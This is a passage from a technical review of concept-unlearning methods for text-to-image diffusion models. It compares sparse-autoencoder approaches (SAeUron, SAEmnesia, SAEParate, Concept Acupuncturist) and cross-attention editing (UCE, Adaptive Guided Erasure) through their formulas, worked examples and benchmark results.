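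Suppose the cat feature has an activation of 4 at one position, that its average over cat pictures is 2.5, and that the multiplier is $-1$. If 4 is above the overall average, the new activation is

$$-1\times 2.5\times 4=-10$$

Switching the cat feature off would have changed its value from 4 to 0. SAeUron instead changes it to −10, moving the vector 14 units rather than 4. ESD's training target similarly goes past the neutral prediction to the opposite side. SAeUron presumably does this for the same reason, to outweigh traces of the concept that other features or layers still carry.

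Overshooting does more damage when feature directions overlap. Suppose the direction of a second feature, for fur, has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the cat feature's. Switching off the cat feature would shift the vector by 1.2 units along the fur direction, while reversing it would shift the vector by 4.2. Reversal also gives the decoder a negative feature value, which it rarely received in training because the active features were the 32 largest of 20,480 values and therefore almost always positive. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* attributes visible artifacts to edits of this kind.

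Another odd property of the formula is that its effect depends on the scale of the activations, because it multiplies two of them. If the cat feature's activation were 0.4 and its average 0.25, a tenth of the values above, the result would be $-0.1$, and a multiplier of $-1$ would do little more than switch the feature off. The same multiplier can therefore have a mild effect on one feature and a severe effect on another. Cywiński and Deja describe the multiplier as "normalized by" the average activation, which suggests division, but their formula and pseudocode both multiply. Division would have given $-1.6$ in both examples, so the strength would depend on how active the feature is relative to its average.

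### Evidence that features carry concepts

Cywiński and Deja tested whether a few features are enough to tell concepts apart. At each denoising step, they recorded the feature activations for pictures of the 20 object classes in UnlearnCanvas. A simple classifier then labelled each picture by a vote among the five other pictures with the most similar activations. The activations came only from the U-Net's prompt-free predictions, so the features could not just be reflecting the word "cat" in the prompt, although the prompt had already shaped the noisy picture.

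With about two selected features per object, the classifier was highly accurate at most steps. For styles, one selected feature per style did about as well as all 20,480. This is good evidence that concepts are localised, in the sense that a small set of features distinguishes them. But the same number of randomly chosen features also identified objects much better than chance. Cywiński and Deja take this as a sign that the SAE has learned meaningful features. It also means that features SAeUron leaves alone contain information about the object. Some of that information may be harmless, since a feature for grass could help identify horses without being enough to generate one.

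Heatmaps show where in the picture the selected features are active. The features for butterflies respond to the butterfly in any style and against any background. The features for the Bricks style respond to patches with the brick-like pattern, mostly in the background. Cywiński and Deja also gave heatmaps to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, and asked it to describe what the highlighted areas had in common. It described parts of the objects: faces, eyes and ears for rabbits, and branches and clusters of leaves for trees.

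A feature could still activate where a style appears in a picture without helping to produce that style. To check this, Cywiński and Deja gave the model an empty prompt and added the directions of high-scoring style features to its activations at each step. They scaled each direction by the feature's average activation in pictures of that style, times a positive multiplier. The resulting pictures took on the matching styles, including Picasso and Pastel. The evidence is a handful of examples, but it shows that these features can cause a style as well as detect one.

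SAeUron removes styles well, with an unlearning accuracy of 95.80%. Cywiński and Deja reached this using one feature at each step and a multiplier of $-1$ for every style, without tuning each style separately. ESD's accuracy is slightly higher, but it damages other styles far more. In an earlier version of the SAeUron paper, where unlearning accuracy was 96.76%, the classifier still recognised 98.70% of other styles and 98.10% of objects, both higher than with ESD. SAeUron also removed six styles one after another while preserving much more of the model's other abilities than competing methods. CeFlune, by contrast, became noticeably weaker when removing five concepts together.

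SAeUron's best result outside the benchmark is in removing nudity. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 743 exposed body parts in the unmodified model's pictures and 18 in SAeUron's. The CLIP score fell only from 31.34 to 30.89, so the model still followed its prompts about as well as before.

### Objects need more features and more tuning

The same procedure works less well for objects. In the final version of the paper, unlearning accuracy on objects is 78.82%, 17 percentage points below the figure for styles, and Cywiński and Deja had to choose the number of features and the multiplier separately for each class. Some of their choices are:

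| Object | Features per step | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | −15 |
| Dogs | 2 | −20 |
| Frogs | 5 | −5 |
| Bears | 10 | −30 |
| Humans | 25 | −20 |
| Trees | 30 | −25 |
| Waterfalls | 30 | −30 |

The average over all 20 classes is about 15 features, which is fewer than one in a thousand, so objects are still localised in the sense of depending on a small set of features. But a developer can't know in advance how large the set has to be. Even the mildest multiplier for objects is five times the one for styles. One plausible reason is that an object consists of parts, and the model can still draw a recognisable tree from the trunk and branches after losing the leaves. Another is that up.1.1 is only one of the blocks that produce objects, as the block experiment indicated, so its features would need a strong reversal to cancel what the other blocks contribute.

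The settings are only loosely determined. For waterfalls, the multiplier was $-1$ in an earlier version of the paper and $-30$ in the final one. The earlier version used 1.9 features per object on average and reported a higher unlearning accuracy, 84.23%, but the classifier recognised the requested style in only 76.78% of the pictures used to test retention. When Cywiński and Deja varied both settings for cats, dogs and towers, they found similar performance over a broad range, except at extreme values. They acknowledge that complicated classes such as humans are harder to remove.

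### Features that change during denoising

Some of SAeUron's features are active only early in the denoising run and others only late, so they do not meet a strict reading of the stability claim, which requires the same features to represent a concept at every step. More features score highly for a concept in the early steps than in the late ones, when only a few remain specific to it. The timing also differs between kinds of concept. For styles, the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier starts to rise only around step 30, later than for objects.

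SAeUron handles this by selecting features separately at each step. "One feature per style" therefore means one feature per step, and a full run may use several. This is stable enough for the method as long as the right feature at any given step is the same for every prompt and seed. However, the program must select a style feature from the first step, when the features still carry little information about style, so it may reverse one that serves another purpose.

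Removing dogs makes the model's cats noticeably worse, and removing cats also damages dogs. Cywiński and Deja traced the problem to the first ten steps, where SAeUron selects feature 17704 for both animals. Heatmaps show that the feature is active on their heads. In later steps, the features selected for one animal respond weakly or not at all to the other. The early feature is localised and responds reliably to cats, but it isn't specific to them, so suppressing it also damages dogs. An advantage of the method is that its developers could identify the single feature responsible. Leaving that feature active would probably prevent the damage to dogs, but a cat's head might then remain in the image.

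### Concepts without a visual feature

SAeUron hardly works on abstract concepts. Cywiński and Deja tried it on the other kinds of inappropriate content in I2P, using a detector called Q16 to classify the images. The unmodified model produced inappropriate images for 46.9% of the prompts, and SAeUron reduced this to 44.6%. ESD-x reduced it to 31.1% and SLD, at a medium setting, to 28.2%. In three of the six categories, the rate rose slightly with SAeUron, from 44.2% to 45.4% for hate, from 37.5% to 40.7% for harassment and from 46.3% to 46.9% for violence.

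Cywiński and Deja explain that their features correspond to visual elements such as a cat's ears or whiskers. The method can remove blood, which has a characteristic look, but a picture can be hateful or threatening because of how ordinary things are arranged in it. If this explanation is right, no small set of features separates pictures with such a concept from pictures without it, so the localisation claim is false for these concepts, at least in the block and SAE that Cywiński and Deja used. ESD and SLD don't need such a set, because they work on the model's noise predictions for a word or list of words, which can reflect everything the model associates with "hate".

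### A re-test on ordinary Stable Diffusion

Li and colleagues included SAeUron in their tests of CeFlune and got far worse results. They used it to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked for apples, cups, sofas, bicycles and dogs, with 100 prompts for each. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, didn't find the requested object in any of the pictures. For the unmodified model, the object was missing from 0.7% of pictures. The average CLIP score, multiplied by 100, fell from 30.38 to 14.87, so the pictures had little to do with their prompts. ESD and ConceptPrune removed Van Gogh's style less completely, but their CLIP scores on the same objects stayed at about 29.

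The other results cast doubt on reading this as a complete failure of suppression, in which one style's features support everything else the model can draw. Li and colleagues also removed five other concepts one at a time and measured the CLIP score on everyday captions. The unmodified model scored 25.75, and SAeUron scored between 12.83 and 14.45 whether the target was nudity, a parachute or a tench (a kind of fish). If the damage came from features that the target shares with other concepts, it should vary with the target. Such similar scores suggest a fault common to all the runs, such as an SAE that reconstructs the activations badly even when no selected feature is active.

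The results for nudity support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues found that the CLIP score fell by 44%, from 25.75 to 14.45, whereas Cywiński and Deja had reported a fall of about 1%. The two teams' scores have different baselines and are not directly comparable, but a difference in captions is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One possible cause is a mismatch between the SAE and the model, since an SAE trained on UnlearnCanvas's fine-tuned model could easily misrepresent the activations of ordinary Stable Diffusion. Li and colleagues may have reused such an SAE. They generally used official weights where these existed, and otherwise the original code and settings. Cywiński and Deja have released SAEs for up.1.1 and up.1.2, the two blocks they used for UnlearnCanvas. In the re-test, SAeUron's intervention involved 52.45 million parameters, exactly the size of one SAE with 1,280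 inputs and 20,480 features. Removing parachutes took 31 minutes, while the original SAE for objects needed almost 28 hours of training. Both figures are consistent with a reused SAE, but also with a short training run by Li and colleagues.

Running the model with the SAE in place but without reversing any feature would help show whether the SAE's reconstruction or the selected features caused the low CLIP score. If the score stayed near 14, the reconstruction would be at fault, and the re-test would not be evidence about whether Van Gogh's features are shared. If it returned to about 25, the selected features would be responsible. Until someone runs this control, the re-test is better evidence that SAeUron is hard to transfer to another model than that its features are entangled.

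### How much the benchmark helps

Most of the evidence for clean removal comes from UnlearnCanvas, a collection of restyled photographs whose design suits the method. Style and content vary independently in this collection, so horses and sandwiches appear equally often in the style of Van Gogh. His real paintings contain many wheat fields and few sandwiches, so training on ordinary pictures puts less pressure on a model to separate his brushwork from his subjects. Fine-tuning on the benchmark may therefore have created some of the separation that the SAE finds.

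The SAE also learns from the same styles that the benchmark tests. Cywiński and Deja tested the effect of this by training an SAE on only 25 of the 50 styles. Unlearning accuracy was 99.76% for those 25 but 51.00% for the other 25, where the classifier also recognised only 67.38% of the styles that should have stayed. The diffusion model could draw all 50 styles, so the SAE lacked a suitable feature. Cywiński and Deja count the 51%, which is well above zero, as successful generalisation. However, a developer who needed to remove a style missing from the SAE's training pictures would fail about half the time and considerably damage other styles.

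The prompts give styles an easier test than objects. To score features for styles, Cywiński and Deja used 20 varied descriptions, such as a cat in a superhero cape leaping between buildings, and ended each with "in {style} style". The benchmark's fixed test prompt names the style in the same words, so SAeUron's high score on styles is evidence only of stability across subjects. It doesn't cover a user who describes Van Gogh's brushwork without naming him. For objects, the scoring prompts had no style at the end, so the selected features had to work in 50 styles that were absent during selection. This difference may explain some of the gap between 95.80% for styles and 78.82% for objects.

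The competing methods were tested on the same model and prompts, so an easy benchmark alone doesn't explain why SAeUron preserves other styles better than ESD. However, SAeUron had more information, because its SAE was trained on activations from the benchmark's styles, while ESD uses only the target's name. Most of these advantages don't apply to the nudity result, because I2P's prompts vary widely in wording, and the selected features still activated often enough that suppressing them left only 18 detections.

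## SAEmnesia and SAEParate: training one feature to carry one concept

SAeUron's trouble with objects comes partly from feature splitting. An SAE trained without labels may learn one feature for a cat's ears, one for its whiskers and another for the blurred shape of its head in the early steps. If a developer trying to remove cats suppresses too few of these features, a recognisable cat can remain in the picture, but suppressing more raises the risk of losing one that the model also uses to draw dogs or rabbits.

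Splitting also increases the number of test runs needed to find the right settings. *SAEmnesia*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, counts 7 possible multipliers and up to 30 features per object, so an exhaustive search takes up to 7 × 30 = 210 runs. If a single feature represented the whole cat, the developer would only need to try the 7 multipliers. The SAEmnesia method trains the SAE with labels to create such a feature.

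### How SAEmnesia ties a concept to a feature

Training begins as in SAeUron, with an SAE that learns to reconstruct activations from up.1.1 without labels. The program then scores every feature with SAeUron's formula and assigns each concept $c$ its highest-scoring feature, $i_c$. In a second round of training, every activation carries the object and style named in its prompt, and the SAE minimises

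$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}+\beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}+\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{1}$$

The first term is SAeUron's own loss, which keeps the reconstruction accurate. The next is the concept assignment loss, which for one activation vector is

$$\ell=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\ln\big(1+e^{-v_c}\big)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ labelled concepts in the prompt, and $v_c$ is the value of the assigned feature $i_c$ before TopK. Averaging $\ell$ over a batch gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}$. For a vector from a cat picture, the loss is 0.69 if the cat feature has a value of 0 and 0.02 if it has a value of 4. Training therefore pushes the cat feature to respond strongly whenever the prompt mentions a cat. Because the label comes from the prompt, a patch of background in a cat picture also counts as an example of a cat.

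This term only raises the assigned feature. It doesn't lower the cat feature on pictures of dogs or weaken other features that respond to cats. The term $\mathcal{L}_1$ partly does this by penalising the size of all feature values, so features shrink unless another term keeps them large.

The decorrelation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}$ separates groups of concepts. For objects and styles it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|\,|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{O}}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{S}}\rho(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{a}_j)$$

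where $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ hold the features assigned to objects and to styles, $\mathbf{a}_i$ lists feature $i$'s values over the batch, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two such lists. With 20 objects and 50 styles, it averages 1,000 correlations. If the cat feature tends to be high whenever the Van Gogh feature is high, the loss rises. The formula uses signed correlations, so a negative correlation lowers the loss further, although two independent concepts should have a correlation of zero.

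The developers chose $\beta=3$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$. With $\beta=10$, the model produced completely white images, so the labels can overwhelm the reconstruction.

To remove cats, the program reverses the assigned feature with SAeUron's formula. SAEmnesia uses the same feature at every denoising step, whereas SAeUron can select different features at each step, so SAEmnesia is closer to the strict form of the stability claim.

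Training had the intended effect on the SAE. The highest feature score for flowers rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, with one clear peak at feature 11979. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only the top feature for each object did almost as well as one using all 20,480. The multipliers also became milder, averaging −6.60 instead of −21.25. Each training step takes 385 milliseconds, compared with 71 for SAeUron, but the developer trains the SAE only once, and the shorter search saves 203 test runs for every concept.

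### How much better than SAeUron?

*SAEmnesia* reports an average of 91.51% for removing objects on UnlearnCanvas, taken over unlearning accuracy and the two retain accuracies. It presents this as a gain of 9.22 points over SAeUron. The size of the gain depends heavily on which SAeUron results one uses:

| Results | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
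| SAeUron, earlier version of the paper | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% | 83.69% |
| SAeUron, run by SAEmnesia's developers | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |
| SAeUron, final version of the paper | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% | 89.96% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% |

*SAEmnesia* obtained the 82.29% by running SAeUron's public code and checkpoints. The margin shrinks to 1.55 points against the final figures from Cywiński and Deja. An appendix to *SAEmnesia* gives different component figures for the same SAEmnesia model, and their mean of 91.17% would reduce the margin further, to 1.21 points.

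SAEmnesia and SAeUron differ more in their component scores than in their averages. SAEmnesia removes the target almost 16 points more often than SAeUron's final version, but preserves other objects about 4 points less well and styles 7 points less well. The average doesn't show this trade-off, and would even give 67% to a model that removes nothing and keeps everything. On the published figures, SAEmnesia is the better choice only if the developer cares more about removal than about side effects.

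Outdated multipliers probably don't explain the gap between the two sets of SAeUron results. The multipliers that *SAEmnesia* lists for SAeUron match those in the final SAeUron paper for cats, dogs, waterfalls and other objects. The gap could still come from a difference in the number of features or in how the code handles the SAE's reconstruction error.

SAEmnesia also removed nine objects in sequence, from bears to waterfalls, applying each new multiplier alongside the earlier ones. It ended with an unlearning accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron, a far larger gap than for single objects. But even with a dedicated feature for each object, the removals damaged much of what the model should still have been able to draw. Accuracy on what should have remained, averaged over objects and styles, was only 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for SAeUron.

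### What a dedicated feature doesn't fix

Cats and dogs still interfere with each other. In the version of SAEmnesia used for the main results, they share their most active feature at ten denoising steps, as many as in SAeUron. The decorrelation loss compares objects with styles, so it doesn't separate one animal from another. The assignment rule picks the best feature for each concept independently, so two concepts could also receive the same one. A version trained with labels from the start reduced the overlap to three steps, but its average was slightly lower, at 90.85%.

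SAEmnesia didn't confine nudity to one feature. When it reversed a single feature on the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 47 exposed body parts, compared with 18 for SAeUron. Reversing two features with a multiplier of −600 reduced the count to 9. Two features is still far fewer than the 205 that SAeUron needed, according to *SAEmnesia*. The CLIP score and FID are identical to two decimal places in the one-feature and two-feature tests, which is surprising for such different interventions, so the evidence that the stronger one preserves image quality is weak.

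Labels also help preserve concepts that aren't being removed, so a developer who wants to remove cats benefits from labelling the styles to keep. When the SAE learned from object labels alone, it preserved styles in 75.09% of cases. Adding style labels raised this to 86.46%, and the decorrelation loss added about two more percentage points. SAEmnesia improved little on SAeUron for styles it had no labels for. After training on half of the styles, it removed the other half with an unlearning accuracy of 53.07%, compared with 50.69% for SAeUron. SAEmnesia acknowledges that labelling 70 concepts is manageable but that labelling 20,000 might not be.

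### SAEParate: separating patterns instead of features

A request to remove "Dogs in Cartoon style" should leave other dogs and other cartoons intact. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that when SAeUron removed these dogs, it also damaged "Flowers in Cartoon style". The paper attributes this to the SAE's shared features. An SAE can reconstruct both pictures efficiently by using the same features for their cartoon look, so suppressing those features to remove the dogs also affects the flowers.

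Their method, SAEParate, lets a concept use several features but trains the SAE so that different concepts produce different patterns of activity. The program first summarises each picture at a given step with one vector:

$$r_i=\sum_p \alpha_{i,p}\,z_{i,p}$$

Here $z_{i,p}$ holds the feature values at position $p$, and $\alpha_{i,p}$ is the share of cross-attention that connects this position to the words for the concept. A patch showing the dog thus counts for more than a patch of sky, which avoids SAEmnesia's problem of treating every patch as an example of a dog. The program scales each summary to length 1, giving $u_i$, and adds a contrastive loss to the usual reconstruction loss:

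$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{P}(i)}\log\frac{\exp(u_i^{\top}u_j/T)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i^{\top}u_k/T)}$$

The set $\mathcal{P}(i)$ contains the other summaries in the batch with the same label as $u_i$, including one from a neighbouring denoising step. The loss falls when the summaries in $\mathcal{P}(i)$ resemble $u_i$ and those with other labels do not. With $T=0.07$, a summary whose similarity to $u_i$ is 0.9 has about 300 times the weight of one at 0.5, so the training concentrates on concepts that are easy to confuse. When the target combines a style and an object, pictures that share only one of them get four times the normal weight as negative examples.

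Kim and colleagues also added a nonlinear layer to the encoder, because they expected a single matrix to be too simple to separate overlapping concepts. The decoder remains linear, and removal follows SAeUron's procedure. Cats and dogs each need two features, with a multiplier of −0.1.

On single objects, SAEParate reached an unlearning accuracy of 95.20% and preserved 95.91% of other objects and 94.26% of styles. Its average of 95.12% is about five points above SAeUron's final figure, and it preserves concepts about as well as SAeUron while removing far more. The difference is larger for combinations:

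| Method | Combination removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated combinations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.00% | 16.98% | 75.84% | 71.90% | 56.93% |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.00% | 59.58% | 11.18% | 54.60% | 51.59% |
| SAEParate | 94.11% | 93.49% | 91.66% | 98.82% | 94.52% |

The two consistency scores measure how well a method preserves pictures that share the target's style or its object, but not both. SAEmnesia's low scores suggest that one feature per concept works badly for combinations, but it wasn't designed for this task. Kim and colleagues adapted it by giving every style–object pair its own feature and switching off the decorrelation loss. SAEParate was trained on the target combinations with a loss written for the task. The comparison is therefore more useful as evidence that shared features are avoidable than as a ranking of the methods.

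The experiments leave some doubt about whether SAEParate works by separating concepts. In tests on an eighth of the training prompts, the contrastive loss alone raised unlearning accuracy from 58.14% to 83.82%, though the average similarity between concepts barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.71. The extra layer alone reduced similarity to 0.64 but also lowered accuracy to 47.55%. With both changes, similarity fell to 0.06 and accuracy rose to 95.59%.

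### Localised in the autoencoder or in the generator

Both methods use labels to produce a localised description of a concept. The labelled training changes the set of directions the SAE uses to describe activations. It does not change the generator, so the activations that enter the SAE stay the same.

Suppose that a typical cat activates two perpendicular directions, $\mathbf{d}_1$ for ears and $\mathbf{d}_2$ for whiskers, with strengths 3 and 4. An SAE with a feature for each direction splits the concept of a cat across two features. Labelled training could replace them with one feature in the direction $(3\mathbf{d}_1+4\mathbf{d}_2)/5$, which would have an activation of 5. Switching it off would remove both parts, although the generator would still represent cats with the same two directions. If another cat had strengths 1 and 4, perhaps because its ears were hidden, the new feature would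 have an activation of 3.8, and switching it off would reduce the vector's length from 4.1 to 1.6 instead of to zero. A single feature can therefore work less well for unusual cats than for typical ones.

A reasonable reply in SAEmnesia's defence is that a developer who wants to stop a model drawing cats needs a reliable control and doesn't need to know how the model naturally represents cats. Reversing the trained feature removes most objects, so the feature's direction does affect the picture. The developer can see which feature the program is changing, and detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. On this view, it doesn't matter whether training found the localisation or created it.

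This is enough to control the listed concepts on prompts like those in the tests, but it is weak evidence that the locality assumption holds for the generator. The high feature scores and accurate classification mainly confirm that the SAE learned its labels, which is what the training rewarded. A better test would assign one feature to an arbitrary group, such as cats, towers and sandwiches, and train it in the same way. If reversing that feature removed the whole group cleanly, success with cats alone would be little evidence that cats have a natural place in the model.

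The result does show that the activations contain enough information to recognise a cat. For SAEmnesia, whose encoder is a single matrix, that information is available along one direction. SAEParate's encoder can combine directions nonlinearly, and its results depend on this. When Kim and colleagues made the extra layer linear but kept the contrastive loss, unlearning accuracy fell from 95.20% to 74.02% and the average fell to 89.28%, slightly below SAeUron's final figure. They kept the removal settings fixed, so separate tuning might reduce the drop. Still, much of the separation appears to come from computation in the encoder that the generator may not perform.

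### Using features to choose what to retrain

*Concept Acupuncturist* uses an SAE to decide how to edit the generator's weights and then discards it, so nobody can recover the concept by deleting the SAE, as they could with SAeUron and SAEmnesia. The main experiments use SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates an image in one to four steps. The method uses public SAEs that other researchers trained for general use, so it doesn't train a feature to represent the target.

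The program scores the features in four cross-attention blocks and picks the block with the highest-scoring feature for the concept. Within it, the program suppresses every feature whose score $s_j$ is at least a fifth of the maximum:

$$\tilde z_j=a\,\frac{s_j}{s_{\max}}\,z_j,\qquad a<0$$

Decoding these values gives the output that the block would have produced with the SAE attached. The program then retrains the block to produce that output on its own, by minimising

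$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}=\mathcal{L}_{c}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\neg c}$$

The first term is the squared distance from the corrected outputs on prompts with the concept, and the second is the squared distance from the original outputs on other prompts. The program stores the block's inputs in advance, so it doesn't have to generate pictures during training, which cuts training time by 46%.

The procedure is the same for attributes, such as nudity and Van Gogh's style, as for objects, but the features involved differ. Suppressing feature 4913 in one block was enough to remove nudity, but no single one of the five most active features for churches could be suppressed to remove churches. Removing churches and parachutes involved more features, and the developers gave more weight to preserving other content, setting $\lambda$ to 1.8 and 2.0 instead of 0.2.

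The results divide less neatly between attributes and objects. When Concept Acupuncturist was used with four denoising steps, a classifier failed to find nudity in 97.60% of the images meant to show it, churches in 70.40%, Van Gogh's style in 62.48% and parachutes in 46.00%. For the unmodified model, the figures were between 0.80% and 11.60%. Concept Acupuncturist averaged 69.12% over the four concepts and SAeUron averaged 22.86%, with similar FID scores.

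On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron removed slightly more than Concept Acupuncturist (97.40% compared with 95.40%), but its average FID was much higher (266.78 compared with 82.29). Its FID was above 218 for every target. Li and colleagues also got poor results with SAeUron on this model, so the damage more likely comes from SAeUron transferring badly to ordinary Stable Diffusion than from one unlucky choice of features.

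Removing two concepts at once worked better when they were in different blocks. Nudity and Van Gogh's style were in separate blocks, so the developers combined the two retrained blocks. Removal stayed at about 98% for nudity and 92% for Van Gogh's style, although FID worsened for both. Churches and parachutes shared a block, so the developers retrained it for one and then the other. Removal of churches fell from 80% to 64%, while removal of parachutes stayed close to 40%.

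## Suppressing the concept in the text signal

The neuron and feature methods work inside the image network, where activations change with the seed and the denoising step. The network receives the prompt as a list of vectors, so a developer can instead remove the concept from the matrices that process those vectors, from the vectors themselves, or from the prompt.

### Why the assumption looks strongest here

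Stable Diffusion's text encoder splits a prompt into at most 77 tokens and computes a vector for each, which has 768 numbers in version 1.4. The calculation uses no random noise, so the same prompt always gives the same vectors. The encoder runs only once per image, and the U-Net reuses its output at every denoising step. In the notation of the first section, the activity $m_c(y,s,t)$ of a set of text features therefore doesn't depend on the seed $s$ or the step $t$, so the stability claim only has to hold across prompts.

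A named concept is also easier to locate in the text than in the image, because it has its own tokens. In the prompt "a horse in the style of Van Gogh", the artist's name has a known position, while his brushstrokes can appear anywhere in the picture.

Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) add in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* that even a small change to the U-Net can have unexpected effects, because the network runs dozens of times for each picture. He, Weng and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Single Neuron Works* that text vectors are smaller than the U-Net's activations, so a sparse autoencoder can process them faster.

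However, the tokens are not fully separate. Inside the encoder, each token's vector takes in information from earlier words, so a concept named early in the prompt also affects the vectors of later words. The image network can also still draw the concept if a paraphrase or a non-text input triggers it, which may happen even after the text signal is suppressed.

### UCE: rewriting the matrices that read the text

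Unified Concept Editing (UCE), published in 2024 by a team that included several of ESD's developers, changes the key and value matrices of cross-attention. Let $W_0$ be one of these matrices, $E$ the text vectors of the target concepts and $P$ the text vectors of the concepts to keep. UCE replaces $W_0$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c\in E}\lVert Wc-v_c^{*}\rVert^2+\sum_{p\in P}\lVert Wp-W_0\,p\rVert^2$$

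The first sum pulls the output for each target towards a chosen output $v_c^{*}$, usually the original matrix's output for a harmless replacement. To remove Van Gogh, a developer could use the output for "art". The second sum keeps the outputs for the other concepts close to their original values. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, trace this objective to an earlier method, TIME, which had the first sum and a general penalty on changing the matrix. UCE added the list of concepts to keep.

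This is a least-squares problem, so its solution is a formula. For a single target $c$,

$$W=W_0+(v^{*}-W_0c)\,c^{\top}N^{-1},\qquad N=cc^{\top}+\sum_{p\in P}pp^{\top}$$

If the listed vectors don't span the whole space, $N$ has no inverse. TIME's penalty solves this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $N$. The program evaluates the formula once for each matrix and needs no images or training steps.

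UCE assumes that the text vector of the concept's name is the concept's pattern, rather than searching for the pattern. The result therefore depends on which vector is used. UCE's public code uses only the vector of the last token in a name. This works for "Van Gogh", but for "golf ball" it mainly replaces "ball". If the replacement is "sphere", the model in effect processes the prompt as "golf sphere" and often still generates a golf ball.

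### What happens when concepts overlap

The formula also shows how much the edit disturbs a concept that the developer wants to keep. Write $\Delta W=W-W_0$ for the change to the matrix. Its effects on a kept vector $p$ and on the target are

$$\Delta W\,p=(v^{*}-W_0c)\,(c^{\top}N^{-1}p),\qquad \Delta W\,c=(v^{*}-W_0c)\,(c^{\top}N^{-1}c)$$

The brackets on the right are single numbers, so both outputs move along the same line, the one from the target's old output to its replacement. The relative size of the two movements is

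$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\,p\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W\,c\rVert}=\frac{|c^{\top}N^{-1}p|}{c^{\top}N^{-1}c}$$

The numerator is an inner product between the target and the kept concept, weighted by $N^{-1}$, which gives less weight to directions in which the listed vectors have large components. The larger this overlap is, the more the edit disturbs the kept concept.

For example, suppose that text vectors had only two dimensions. The target is the English springer, a dog breed, at $(1,0)$. The developer wants to keep Clumber spaniels, at $(0.8,0.6)$, and churches, at $(0,1)$. Then

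$$N=\begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.48\\0.48&1.36\end{pmatrix},\qquad c^{\top}N^{-1}=(0.68,\,-0.24)$$

Multiplying this row by each vector gives the fraction of the displacement $v^{*}-W_0c$ by which each concept moves. The last column repeats the calculation with churches left out of the list.

| Concept | Churches on the list | Churches not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| English springer (target) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
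| Clumber spaniel | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Church | −0.24 | −1.33 |

With both concepts on the list, the springer moves only 68% of the way to its replacement, and the spaniel moves 59% as far as the springer. Churches move in the opposite direction, although their vector is perpendicular to the springer's. Three vectors in two dimensions can't move independently, so the least-squares fit spreads the error among them. Without churches on the list, the edit removes the springer completely and leaves the spaniel unchanged, but churches move further than the target.

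Real text vectors have 768 dimensions, which leaves more room to change one concept without moving others, and a penalty on changing the matrix would limit extreme shifts like the one for churches. But the example shows that listing concepts to keep doesn't guarantee that unlisted concepts are preserved, and that a crowded list can't protect everything on it. The formula describes the output of one matrix, so it doesn't determine how much the finished picture changes.

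UCE does the most damage to other concepts when it removes several concepts together. It preserved other object classes fairly well when it removed one class at a time. When Bui and colleagues removed five of the ten classes at once, the classifier recognised none of them, but it recognised the remaining classes in only 23.4% of images, compared with 78.0% for the original model.

### Damage falls mainly on related concepts

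Bui and colleagues also measured how removing one concept damages others. They chose 25 objects in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment), removed one object at a time by mapping it to an empty prompt, and generated 500 images of every object. For each pair, they measured how much removing the first object reduced the share of images in which a classifier listed the second among its top five guesses. These drops form a graph in which the nodes are concepts and the link weights are the sizes of the drops.

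The graph is sparse. Removing English springers considerably reduced recognition of the other dog breeds but left most vehicles and buildings unaffected. Removing Van Gogh, Taylor Swift, guns or nudity also had little effect on most of the 25 objects. The exceptions were bell cotes (small bell towers) and oboes, which became harder to recognise whatever the researchers removed. The original model already drew both poorly, so a small disturbance may make them unrecognisable. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern, but its fragile concepts were bell cotes and projectors.

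This suggests that the suppressibility claim usually fails in a limited, fairly predictable area. The links are not symmetric, though, so a developer can't use the damage from removing springers to predict how much removing another breed would damage springers. The groups also came from a classifier's guesses about pictures of one object in each group, so "related" partly means "easy for a classifier to confuse".

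The choice of replacement matters too. Mapping springers to an unrelated concept did about as much damage as mapping them to an empty prompt. A synonym did the least damage but hardly removed the target. The best choice was a close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel. UCE's formula may explain this, because every concept moves in proportion to the displacement $v^{*}-W_0c$. A nearby replacement should shorten the displacement and so disturb other concepts less, but a synonym makes it so short that the target barely changes.

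Bui and colleagues turned this into a retraining method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, which automatically searches for a suitable replacement. In the five-class test, the classifier no longer recognised the target in 98.1% of images. It still recognised the other classes in 73.6% of images, close to the original model's 78.0%.

### Protecting the neighbours

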